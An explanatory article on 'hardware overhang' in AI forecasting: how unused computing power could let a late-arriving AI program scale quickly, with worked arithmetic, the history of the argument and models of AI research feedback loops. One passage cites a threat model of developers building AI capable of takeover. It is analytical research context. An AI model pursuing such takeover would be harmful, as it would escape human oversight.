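# Hardware overhang: how uneven progress in computing hardware and AI software could produce a sudden jump, a first-mover advantage or an arms race

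## What is a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang occurs when more computing power already exists than a powerful AI program needs when someone first writes it. The term comes from AI forecasting, where writers use it to explain how AI that can do most human intellectual work might go from nonexistent to abundant very quickly.

In a simple case of hardware overhang, chips get faster and cheaper for several decades, and companies fill large buildings with them, while nobody knows how to write a program that can reason as well as a person. Then one team works it out. The program needs only a small fraction of the machines the team can already rent, so thousands of copies are running within a week. Nobody has to build a chip factory first, because other people bought the machines years ago for other purposes.

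AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasting, uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time the software for them does. If the software comes first, while the hardware it needs is still expensive, the first powerful AI might fill an entire supercomputer. AI Impacts expects such a system to stay rare for a while. Each additional copy would need another supercomputer, so the number of copies could grow only as fast as people built machines or reduced the computing power the program needed.

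### Hardware, software and spare machines

Hardware progress can mean growth in the computing power that a given sum of money buys, which determines how many copies of a program one project can afford to run. It can also mean growth in the total computing power installed, which determines how many copies the world could run. Software progress is improvement in algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow, and is usually measured by how much less computing power they need to produce the same result. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate took place, gives an example from a 2010 report by the US President's science advisers. A benchmark problem in production planning became 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, or three orders of magnitude (factors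 of ten), and better algorithms accounted for the remaining factor of 43,000, or between four and five orders of magnitude.

Both kinds of progress can be uneven. Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth starts out nearly exponential, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. If chips and AI methods follow separate curves, chips can be improving rapidly while AI methods are still near the start of theirs. This view allows for more uneven progress than Ray Kurzweil's "accelerating returns", in which each stage of technology speeds up the next and the overall curve stays smooth.

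Most of today's AI programs are created by training, in which a computer adjusts the program's internal settings using large amounts of data. Training compute is the computing power used once, to create the program, and running compute is what each copy uses whenever it works. The difference matters because, as the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) argued in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, training the first very intelligent machine costs a great deal but the next one costs very little, since its owner can simply transfer the contents of memory. The size of an overhang depends on running compute. The overhang ratio is the computing power available to a project divided by the power needed to run one copy. A project with a ratio of 10,000 can run 10,000 copies, or perhaps fewer copies that are faster or larger.

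The spare machines are usually busy with other work. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that the biggest supercomputers of the day were within a factor of a hundred of the power needed to mimic a human mind. He still thought it unlikely that anyone would use them that way, because scientists needed them for physical simulations that cheaper machines couldn't handle. "Spare" therefore means that an owner could switch a machine to a new program, and would want to if that program earned more than the old work.

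The machines also have to suit the program. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange with critics, Moravec recalled spending part of 1992 trying to fit a robot's mapping program onto a computer with 4,096 processors. He tried half a dozen arrangements, but delays in communication between the processors held the program to about 40 MIPS (million instructions per second), only twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

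Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hardware overhang is one reason people give for expecting a fast takeoff. Another is a software intelligence explosion, which *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes as rapid progress "due to AI improving AI software". The two are easily confused. An overhang is a stock of spare machines that a program can expand into only once. In a software intelligence explosion, each improvement to AI helps produce the next, and this could in principle happen without spare machines.

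### The argument in steps

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, had most of the pieces in place in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). A late breakthrough in software would find hardware far better than it needed, he wrote, and would bring strong first-mover advantages and a temptation to cut corners on safety. Laid out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Computing hardware and AI software improve along separate curves.
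2. Hardware passes the level that a powerful AI program would need, while no such program exists.
3. The program arrives late, after hardware has improved a good deal further.
4. Whoever has the program scales it up at once, on machines that already exist.
5. The first holder thereby gains an advantage that later arrivals cannot easily undo.
6. Rivals foresee this and race to be first.

Any of these can fail. Software progress may depend so closely on hardware that the two never diverge, since researchers with better machines can try more ideas. Or the brain may do far more computing than people suppose, in which case hardware is still far from adequate. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described a 1992 workshop where a minority placed the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the human brain. Another minority suspected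 that the shortfall might be as large as ten orders of magnitude.

Critics have attacked the fourth step most directly. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of takeoff speed in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant asked why cheap and useful hardware would still be unused, since a project would surely have bought plenty of it while its system was well below human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* likewise argues that any promising AI would already be running near the limit of the hardware its makers could get. A reply in the reading group was that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it does nothing useful until it suddenly works. That is possible, but the person who suggested it conceded that spare hardware can't explain the sudden jump in the software, which would need its own explanation.

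The last two steps need support beyond the first four. A lead of a few weeks might be worth little if rivals can copy the program, and rivals will race only if they see a breakthrough coming. Sandberg expected that a late breakthrough would "almost by definition be unanticipated by most groups". He gave this as a reason why few institutions would prepare for one, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that many would race for it.

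### The older hardware argument

The idea of a hardware overhang grew out of a more optimistic "hardware argument", versions of which *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) credits to Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. The argument holds that computing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within about two decades after that.

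Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain is the best known. He compared the retina with computer vision programs that detect edges and motion about as well, and concluded that the retina does the work of a 1,000-MIPS computer. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put its equivalent at 100 million MIPS. He expected machines of that power to be cheap in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that the estimate had risen from one trillion operations per second in 1974 to ten trillion in the 1980s and a hundred trillion (the same 100 million MIPS) in the 1990s. Because the estimated requirement can change a hundredfold in 25 years, it is hard to say when hardware has passed it.

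He also thought that AI performance kept pace with the speed of researchers' machines. If so, there is little room for an overhang, because software follows close behind hardware.

His critics doubted this. The economist Robin Hanson noted that Moravec's examples, such as chess, vision and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they looked limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they believed were limited by knowledge, and there was no particular reason to expect progress on such problems to track the speed of computers. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but had achieved little. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received a huge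 amount of computing power overnight. Hanson then pointed out the odd result that, if extra workers carried no penalty, the best plan would be to create a hardware overhang deliberately by stopping research at once and hiring millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

Some people thought computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI. In the same exchange, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen guessed that adding reprogrammable chips to ordinary computers would provide enough power in 1998, leaving only the programming. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, had similarly believed in the early 1970s that existing computers were sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy had been right, the world would have had a hardware overhang for half a century.

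Solomonoff and Vinge both allowed for software to lag behind hardware. Vinge based his forecast on hardware trends, but he expected many false starts in developing the software, which would arrive only after hardware "substantially more powerful than humans' natural equipment". Solomonoff called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck and thought it would most likely take between 2 and 25 years. He also expected the price of hardware to halve about every four years. At that rate, the price would fall by a factor of about fifty between year 2 and year 25, so a project that found the theory at the end of that range could buy about fifty machines for what one would have cost at the start.

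### Rival names for the same thing, and for other things

The terminology is inconsistent. "Computing overhang" is mostly a synonym for "hardware overhang". Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, use it for the familiar case in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. Once the program is finished, copies of it spread across cheap machines until they outnumber people.

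The term "compute overhang" has a less consistent meaning. The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that researchers use several definitions and that the author's friends gave different answers when asked. It suggests avoiding the term or reserving it for cases where developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Such cases differ from a hardware overhang because the software already exists and developers need only spend more money on training compute. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, prompted by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, raised a similar worry, that large companies could already build a far more powerful system and had not realised it.

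Others have used "overhang" to mean that running a program takes little computing power compared with training it, though a commenter on the AI Impacts blog thought this usage had become less common. This meaning overlaps with that of a hardware overhang. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) keeps the AI Impacts definition and applies it to the machines used for training, which devrandom estimates could run millions of copies of the finished model. The surplus then exists because training needs so much computing power, so an overhang can occur even if software hasn't lagged behind hardware.

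"Algorithmic overhang" sounds as if algorithms are ahead of hardware, but *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* used it to mean that hardware is ahead and today's machines lack a learning algorithm like the brain's. Commenters objected that other people called this a hardware overhang, and the author settled on "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms".

From here on, "hardware overhang" has the AI Impacts meaning, and the hardware requirement is what the first crude but working program needs, before anyone has made it efficient. *Taboo "compute overhang"* dismisses the question of whether enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, because with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough. But if the first program sets the requirement, the question has an answer, though nobody can measure it until that program exists.

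## How do uneven growth curves leave computing power unused?

Whether spare computing power exists on the day the first program runs depends on how much people can get by then and how much the program needs. Both amounts change over time, and neither can improve exponentially forever. The usual equation for an S-curve is the logistic equation:

X′ = r(K − X)X

X is a technology's current level, X′ is how fast X is rising, K is the ceiling on X, and r is a constant that sets the pace. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* applied the equation to knowledge, where K was the upper limit of what anyone could know and growth slowed because each discovery left fewer useful facts to find. For chips, X could be computing power per dollar, and K the most that physics and manufacturing allow.

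While X is tiny compared with K, K − X is almost equal to K, so X′ ≈ rKX, which is exponential growth at the rate rK. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, then slows as X approaches K.

Early data can't show where the ceiling is, because the early growth rate depends only on the product rK. A low ceiling with a high r can therefore give almost the same early curve as a high ceiling with a low r. Suppose two technologies both start at 1 and at first double every two years, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other has a ceiling of 10,000. After six years they stand at 7.94 and 7.99, and no real measurement of chips or algorithms is precise enough to separate them. After 20 years the difference is obvious, at about 506 and 929, but the first technology is already halfway to its ceiling.

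A long run of doublings is weak evidence about when they will stop. Slow progress in AI methods is equally hard to interpret, since it could be the start of a large improvement or most of a small one. Sandberg warned against taking such models too literally and thought they were useful mainly for showing how changing the assumptions changes the outcome.

### The arithmetic of an overhang

Let H(t) be the computing power available to a project on date t, and let R(t) be the computing power that one copy of the first program would need if someone wrote it on that date. H rises as chips improve and budgets grow, and may eventually level off. R falls as algorithms improve, but flattens out near some floor because even a perfect program needs some computing power. On a chart, H starts below R, crosses it and keeps rising. The curves cross on the first date when the project could run a copy if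 somebody knew how to write the program. The gap between H and R then widens until somebody writes it.

The overhang ratio is H/R on the date the program arrives. Suppose R stays fixed and H doubles every two years after passing it. If the program arrives 10 years after the crossing, H has doubled five times and the ratio is 2⁵ = 32. If it arrives after 20 years, the ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A ten-year error in forecasting the program's arrival therefore changes the predicted overhang ratio by a factor of 32.

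The doubling time matters just as much. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) quotes a version of Moore's law in which computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. At that pace, a 20-year delay gives a ratio of about 10,000, ten times the earlier figure.

| Years from crossing to program | H doubles every 2 years | H doubles every 18 months | H doubles every 2 years, then stops at 100 times R | H doubles every 2 years, first program 100 times less efficient |
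|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | about 100 | 32 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1,024 | about 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 30 | 32,768 | about 1 million | 100 | 328 |

The last column assumes that the first program is inefficient and needs 100 times as much computing power as a version that good programmers could eventually produce. The crossing date in the table refers to the efficient version. After 20 years, the project can therefore run about 10 copies of the first program instead of 1,024, and after 10 years it can't run even one at full speed. As people improve the code, the same machines can run up to 100 times as many copies.

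How long this takes depends on the pace of software progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but describes these estimates as very uncertain. An overhang depends instead on the compute needed to run AI. If that fell at similar rates, a hundredfold inefficiency would disappear in about four years at a threefold yearly fall, or in two years at a tenfold one.

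R may also fall before anyone completes the program. Researchers who lack one essential idea can still make other parts of the program more efficient, such as its vision or its search through plans. If this work halves R every two years while H doubles, H/R quadruples every two years, and a 10-year delay multiplies H/R by 1,024 instead of 32.

### Which curve is ahead when the program arrives

If the software comes first, H is still below R when someone works out how to write the program. Suppose H is 1/32 of R. At the same doubling rate, the project has to wait ten years to run one copy at full speed and another ten to run 32, though better code would shorten both waits. In the table's first row, the project can run 32 copies on the first day.

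When hardware comes first, the amount of unused computing power depends on how long the software is delayed, so the cause of the delay matters. A shortage of money and effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a project that could run human-level AI on machines it already owned would have an enormous incentive to write the program. The best candidate is a missing idea that neither money nor faster machines can easily replace.

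Hardware can also stop improving before the software exists. If spending stays constant, the ratio then stops growing. With a ceiling of 100 times R, the ratio is the same whether the program comes 20 or 60 years after the crossing. But H can still grow if a company buys more chips. Spending ten times as much on the same chips could raise the ratio from 100 to 1,000.

Software might also advance suddenly, through one decisive insight. Gradual improvement in both hardware and software doesn't by itself leave any hardware unused. Nearly every task has some known method that would work with enough computing power, even if the amount is absurd. If the computing power needed by the best known method halves every year or two, it will eventually fall to H, and at about that time someone will run the program on more or less all the machines they can get. The ratio of H to the amount needed will then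 be about 1, however late this happens. For the ratio to start at 1,000, the amount needed has to drop suddenly from well above H to a thousandth of H. An insight could cause this, and so could a series of smaller ideas that are useless until the last one is in place.

Bostrom writes that if one key insight long eludes programmers, AI might go from below human level to radically above it without stopping in between. He also describes a system with one part for specialised techniques and another for general reasoning, which always uses whichever part gives the better answer. The general part can improve for years with no visible effect, because the specialised part still gives better answers. Once the general part overtakes it, the whole system starts improving at the general part's pace.

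In *Superintelligence 6*, a participant replied that the second story describes how people could fail to notice steady progress, and doesn't show that progress would be fast. They accepted that a key insight might come last, but thought this rarely happens on a large scale and saw no particular reason to expect it more of intelligence than of any other project. That seems right as an estimate made in advance, though AI could still be an exception.

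### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Shulman and Sandberg presented the fullest early version of the idea at a conference on computing and philosophy in 2010. They criticised the older hardware argument, whose conclusion, as they stated it, was that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the talk, Sandberg found it "pretty plausible" that chips matching the brain would become cheap, and moderately plausible that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. He saw the step from cheap hardware to working software as the weak point.

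In their talk, Shulman and Sandberg found only a weak link between better hardware and better AI in many fields. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision and the automated evolution of new algorithms. They had also let researchers use larger datasets, and the growth of the computer industry had drawn more clever people into computer science. Improvements in software, however, often seemed to produce bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not become more intelligent on anything like that scale.

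They inferred that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen one after another. A researcher can't design the next experiment before seeing the results of the last one, and rare insights don't come much faster when more people look for them. Sandberg's example is that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten years, although the total amount of work is the same. If so, more money or machines won't speed up software development much, and progress will be slow, intermittent and perhaps unpredictable.

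How sharp the takeoff is then depends on when the software arrives. If hardware is the main constraint, the first human-level AI should need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, such as the largest supercomputer of the day or Google's servers. Little would be left to run more copies, so the intelligence explosion would at first grow only as fast as hardware improved, which is the "soft" takeoff of the post's title. If software is the main constraint, the program arrives later, when H/R is higher, so the overhang should be large and the takeoff could be sharp.

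The historical evidence is the weakest part of this argument. In 2010 there was no agreed scale of machine intelligence, so progress in it could not be compared with a billionfold increase in hardware. A billionfold increase is also only about 30 doublings. If each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount to performance, the expected result is about 30 modest improvements, even if hardware caused all of them.

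Shulman, one of the two speakers, later put more weight on hardware. In a comment on LessWrong, he described AI progress as largely a function of computing power, human research effort and serial steps. He judged that, on plausible ways of dividing the credit, hardware growth accounts for more than human labour, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few. He included hardware's indirect effects, such as allowing more experiments and making algorithms that work best on large machines more attractive. If he is right, faster chips also speed up software progress, which shortens the delay and reduces the overhang.

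### From a conference talk to a theory of takeoff

The idea soon became part of a broader case for a fast takeoff. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, an extended abstract for a book on the subject, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) cited Shulman and Sandberg for the claim that if software is the bottleneck, hardware may be able to run AI at far more than human speed by the time someone has designed it. They also cited the ease of copying and editing software and the possibility that AI would improve its own design. They thought these factors together left a comparatively small range of scenarios in which takeoff isn't fairly rapid. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the same case at greater length in the book chapter that followed in 2012. Muehlhauser and Bostrom then suggested that digital minds might run thousands or millions of times faster than human ones.

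Bostrom worked the idea into a general account of takeoff speed. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He then writes:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The equation is only qualitative, as Bostrom says, because nobody has settled on a way to measure any of the three quantities. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance, the denominator. If plenty of computing power is for sale, adding more is an easy way to improve a system even when its algorithms are very hard to improve.

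Bostrom's account is more useful than the bare ratio because he considers how H changes once the program exists. In the short term, doubling the spending buys twice as many computers. A program that runs on a personal computer could scale up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while one that already fills a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale. Buying more machines might add several orders of magnitude, depending on how frugal the project had been, and chips designed for the program might add one or two more. New factories and better chip technology would normally take several years.

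As digital minds took up more of the world's machines, investors would also bid up the price of computing power until running one more copy cost about as much as that copy could earn. A project with no competitors might pay less, because nobody else would have such a profitable use for the machines. The H in the overhang ratio therefore depends on competition as well as the number of chips, and the same machines would give a project a larger H on the first day than after others had learned to write the program.

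Bostrom describes the wasteful first program in his discussion of brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain into software by scanning it in fine detail. If scanning is the last technology to become good enough, computing power will already be abundant, and the engineers will have had little reason to write efficient code. The code would then be easy to make more efficient. A large inefficiency is therefore most likely when hardware is far ahead, and the same machines could run more copies a few years later than the ratio on the first day would suggest.

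Bostrom also applies the idea of an overhang to written content. He imagines an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. Within weeks it has mastered the Library of Congress, using a "content overhang" of books and web pages that people had already written. In *Superintelligence 6*, a commenter asked why a machine that could read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The objection is a good one, since developers have trained language models on vast amounts of internet text long before the models could do most human work. They used the content as soon as it helped at all. They would also use available hardware early if weaker programs could make good use of it.

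### Can a takeoff be late and smooth?

A late but smooth takeoff is easier to defend than Sandberg suggests in *Why early singularities are softer*, where he concludes that it looks hard to argue for coherently. His conclusion assumes that hardware will become powerful enough for human-level AI early, and that the spare computing power will produce rapid progress. A person can doubt either assumption and still expect human-level AI to come late.

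Hardware may also be late. Guesses of the shortfall at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described ranged from three to ten orders of magnitude. If H doubled every two years from 1992, it would close a gap of three orders of magnitude around 2012 and a gap of ten around 2058. If human-level software then arrives in 2060, the ratio is about 17 million on the lower estimate. On the higher estimate it's less than 2, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as people build machines or improve the code. The two forecasts differ only in how much computing they assume the brain does.

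Hardware could also level off soon after passing the requirement, perhaps at three or four times R. Someone who is pessimistic about both chips and software can therefore expect a late and fairly smooth takeoff without contradiction.

A third possibility is that researchers gradually replace ideas with computing power. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's view that with more hardware, people need less understanding to build machine intelligence and are more likely to use brute force. The date of the first program would then depend on H, because each improvement in chips makes some cruder method affordable. The first program would be the crudest one that the available machines could run, so it would use their full capacity whether it arrived in 2030 or 2090. Sandberg's reason for expecting an early program to use nearly everything its makers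 can afford would apply equally well to a late one.

Bostrom thinks that more hardware progress will probably mean a larger overhang. Better chips allow the AI software to arrive sooner, but they also increase the computing power available on whatever date it arrives. The overhang grows only if the second effect is larger, which depends on how much of the missing software brute-force computation can replace.

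The serial bottleneck is also a problem for the idea of a sharp takeoff. Shulman and Sandberg argue that the software comes late because extra researchers don't help much. But the copies that fill the spare machines are extra researchers too. If 10,000 people can't do in one year what 1,000 people do in ten, it's unclear why 10,000 copies of a human-level program should do much better. For example, if a tenth of research time goes on steps that more workers can't shorten, multiplying the workforce by 1,024 makes the research slightly less than ten times as fast.

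An owner could instead run fewer copies at higher speed, so that each gets through a chain of thoughts sooner. Salamon and Bostrom put speed first in their list of reasons to expect rapid change. This answers the objection for work that consists mostly of thinking, provided that the program can use extra processors to run faster and not only to run more copies. It's less convincing for research that depends on experiments, because training a large experimental system takes time on the same machines, and a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster will spend most of that time waiting.

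How much these bottlenecks matter is an open question. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the effort itself or the tools for dividing work among many researchers and combining their results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one such tool. The essay suggests that a shortage of effort has historically been the more important limit. If so, Shulman and Sandberg's explanation of why the software is late is weaker than they thought, but the limit they described could instead begin to matter later, when a sudden supply of AI researchers exceeds what the tools can absorb.

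*Why AI may not foom*, a post on LessWrong, argues for smooth growth. It reasons that an AI equal to all the world's AI researchers would make progress at the same rate as they do, and so would take decades to double its intelligence. In the post's worked example, research begins in 2000 and such an AI arrives in 2080, the median forecast of LessWrong users in 2011. Its software then embodies 80 years of research at the standard pace. Even if its pace rises in proportion to its improvement, it needs about 55 years to double. With an overhang ratio of 1,024, the 55 years would shrink to about 20 days if the spare machines converted fully into faster research, or to between five and six years if a tenth of the work couldn't go any faster. Both of these takeoffs begin in 2080 with the same hardware, and both are too quick to count as slow on Bostrom's scale, but governments would have less than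 three weeks to respond to the first and years to respond to the second.

The other half of the conclusion, that an early takeoff should be soft, also has a gap, because it assumes that a project with no spare machines has to wait for new ones. A software intelligence explosion would make that wait unnecessary. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers one that begins when AI systems can automate AI research. In the notation used here, H stays constant while R falls. A project that could run one copy on the first day, and then made the program ten times more efficient every year, could run 100 copies after two years without buying a chip.

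## What could the first program do with the spare computing power?

A project with spare machines can run more copies of the first program, run each copy faster, or give each copy more computing power per task. All three have limits, and results usually grow more slowly than computing power.

### Copies, speed and size

The simplest use is to run more copies of the program. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) treated copying as one of the main causes of rapid progress. Nobody can copy a skilled adult, so each generation has to train its experts from the beginning. If one AI system became a world expert in some field, its owner could copy it and have a community of experts at once.

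Copies of the program help most when the work divides into separate pieces, such as searching a large body of code for errors. They help much less when each step depends on the last, and they can do only what the original can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that standard models of research treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

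Memory also limits how many copies can run. Copies on the same chips can share the program's settings, but each needs its own record of its task. These records can fill the memory while the processors still have spare capacity.

Running each copy faster avoids some of the trouble of dividing work among more copies. In a worked example from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, replacing every AI researcher with 30 equally good ones makes software progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), while making every researcher 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5). The exponent of 0.5 comes from assuming that half of software progress is due to thinking and half to computing power for experiments. The exponent of 0.3 is lower because it also allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. A project that did both would have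 900 times as much research labour and make progress about 15 times as fast.

Making the program run faster is harder than running more copies of it, however. A language model produces text one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. To get the next word sooner, engineers can split the calculation across more chips, but the chips then have to exchange partial results, and eventually the exchange takes more time than the split saves. Moravec's robot program had the same problem on its 4,096 processors. Loosemore and Goertzel still thought a thousandfold speed-up from electronic parts was a conservative estimate, because neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond. They conceded that a design in which every part had to communicate with every other part might reach its limits sooner.

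The owner can also let each copy think for longer. This needs no new program, and it already improves the performance of "reasoning" models on hard problems. A larger program might be better still, but it requires a new training run, and each copy would take more compute to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that training runs can take three months or more. Better algorithms could shorten them. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a developer could finish a two-month run in 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the program larger. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far developers could take this.

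### Machines left over from training

As devrandom pointed out, a developer that has just trained a powerful model already has the machines to run many copies of it. If it trained a language model on 15 trillion words in 90 days, its machines processed about 1.9 million words a second. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per word as running the finished model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the model's settings. The same machines could therefore produce about 5.8 million words a second, enough for 580,000 copies writing ten words a second each. This estimate doesn't depend on the model's size. The real number would be lower, since chips work less efficiently when they produce text one word at a time.

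Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar figure in Forethought's 2025 report on automating AI research. They estimated that the computing power needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected this to rise to many millions within a few years as developers train larger models on more data. By comparison, they estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do any kind of AI software research, most of them not working on the most advanced systems.

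Critics have asked why useful hardware would still be unused when the first program arrived. Part of the answer is that the developer may have been using all its machines for training, and they become free when training ends. If the developer then fills them with copies of the program, it has to delay training the next model or find more machines.

The estimate is also a poor guide to how much work the copies would do. Eth and Davidson warn that the first AI able to automate research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The more recent estimate by Chan and colleagues has the same weakness. They calculate that one leading developer's computing power in 2026 could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs.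 This assumes that AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs. If the first expert-level program cost a thousand times more to run, the same computing power would support the equivalent of only thousands of researchers.

Loosemore and Goertzel had made the same distinction as AI Impacts, between a first AI that needs a supercomputer and one that runs on common hardware. They thought people could perhaps build hundreds of world-class supercomputers with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. They imagined the AI's intelligence taking five years to double in an expensive, slow-moving supercomputer project, but two months with open-source software on ordinary machines. They thought the need for a supercomputer would slow only the early stages, because hardware would get cheaper and the AI would help to improve it. With today's methods, a program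 can fit both cases, because creating it takes an enormous supercomputer but running each copy takes only a small part of one.

### A single jump or a feedback loop

If the owner of the spare machines uses the copies for AI research, progress suddenly speeds up. It keeps accelerating only if each improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next one arrive sooner, even though the easiest improvements have already been made.

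The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen distinguish three ways a developer might build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to expand the production of computing power more than tenfold. Existing production might be enough, which they note some people call a hardware overhang. Automating research might give a large enough one-time boost to software. Or progress might become self-reinforcing, which Greenblatt considers about 50% likely to be feasible.

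Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software efficient enough to run two researchers on the same machines. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows towards a halt. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then just over 1. The times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months, although physical limits would stop the process in practice.

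The balance is summarised by a number called r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the version where progress fizzles and 1.7 in the one where it explodes.

A large overhang could matter even when r is below 1. Suppose the fizzling version starts with 1,024 researchers instead of one. The first doubling of software efficiency then takes less than an hour and a half. The first four months fit 17 doublings, which make software over 100,000 times more efficient, before the pace falls back to one doubling every two months. This is absurd as a forecast because it assumes that 1,024 researchers can divide two papers' worth of work perfectly. But it shows that the size of the change doesn't depend on r alone.

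The evidence on r comes mostly from comparing past software progress with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for gains these figures miss, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between about 1 and 4 for AI software. But researchers made the past improvements while their computing power was growing, and some of those improvements may have been compute-dependent algorithms, which work well only on larger machines. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed, which includes both outcomes.

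Newer work hasn't settled whether the loop would sustain itself. Tadepalli separates efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do. Greater efficiency eventually stops helping if people still have to do some of the tasks. Greater capability spreads the same machines over more tasks without adding to the automated workforce. Both therefore have to improve fast enough, which in the model means that each needs a return above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency, and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Spare machines would add to the automated workforce but wouldn't change either return, so they would raise the starting speed without making the loop more likely to sustain itself.

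The loop of AI improving AI was probably not self-sustaining in September 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that, for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, though it had been rising. They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some parts of the development process until the other parts hold it back. If code already uses chips at 50% efficiency, for instance, further work can at most double its speed.

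### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden estimate that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. By a year of progress, they mean a year at the recent pace from hardware and software combined.

Their scenario begins when a developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the computing power used for AI research stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to understand the results or check their safety. They assume that the new workforce initially speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They take r to be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and assume that software can become between a million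 and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits.

Many of these numbers are guesses. The median for r starts from the image-recognition figure of 1.4. This is doubled because better training also makes AI more capable, then raised to 4 to allow for improvements made after training. It is then reduced to 3 and then to 1.7 because hardware is fixed, and finally to 1.2 because software improvements may get harder to find by 2030. The estimate of the initial speed-up is based partly on a survey of only five researchers, whose guesses for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times.

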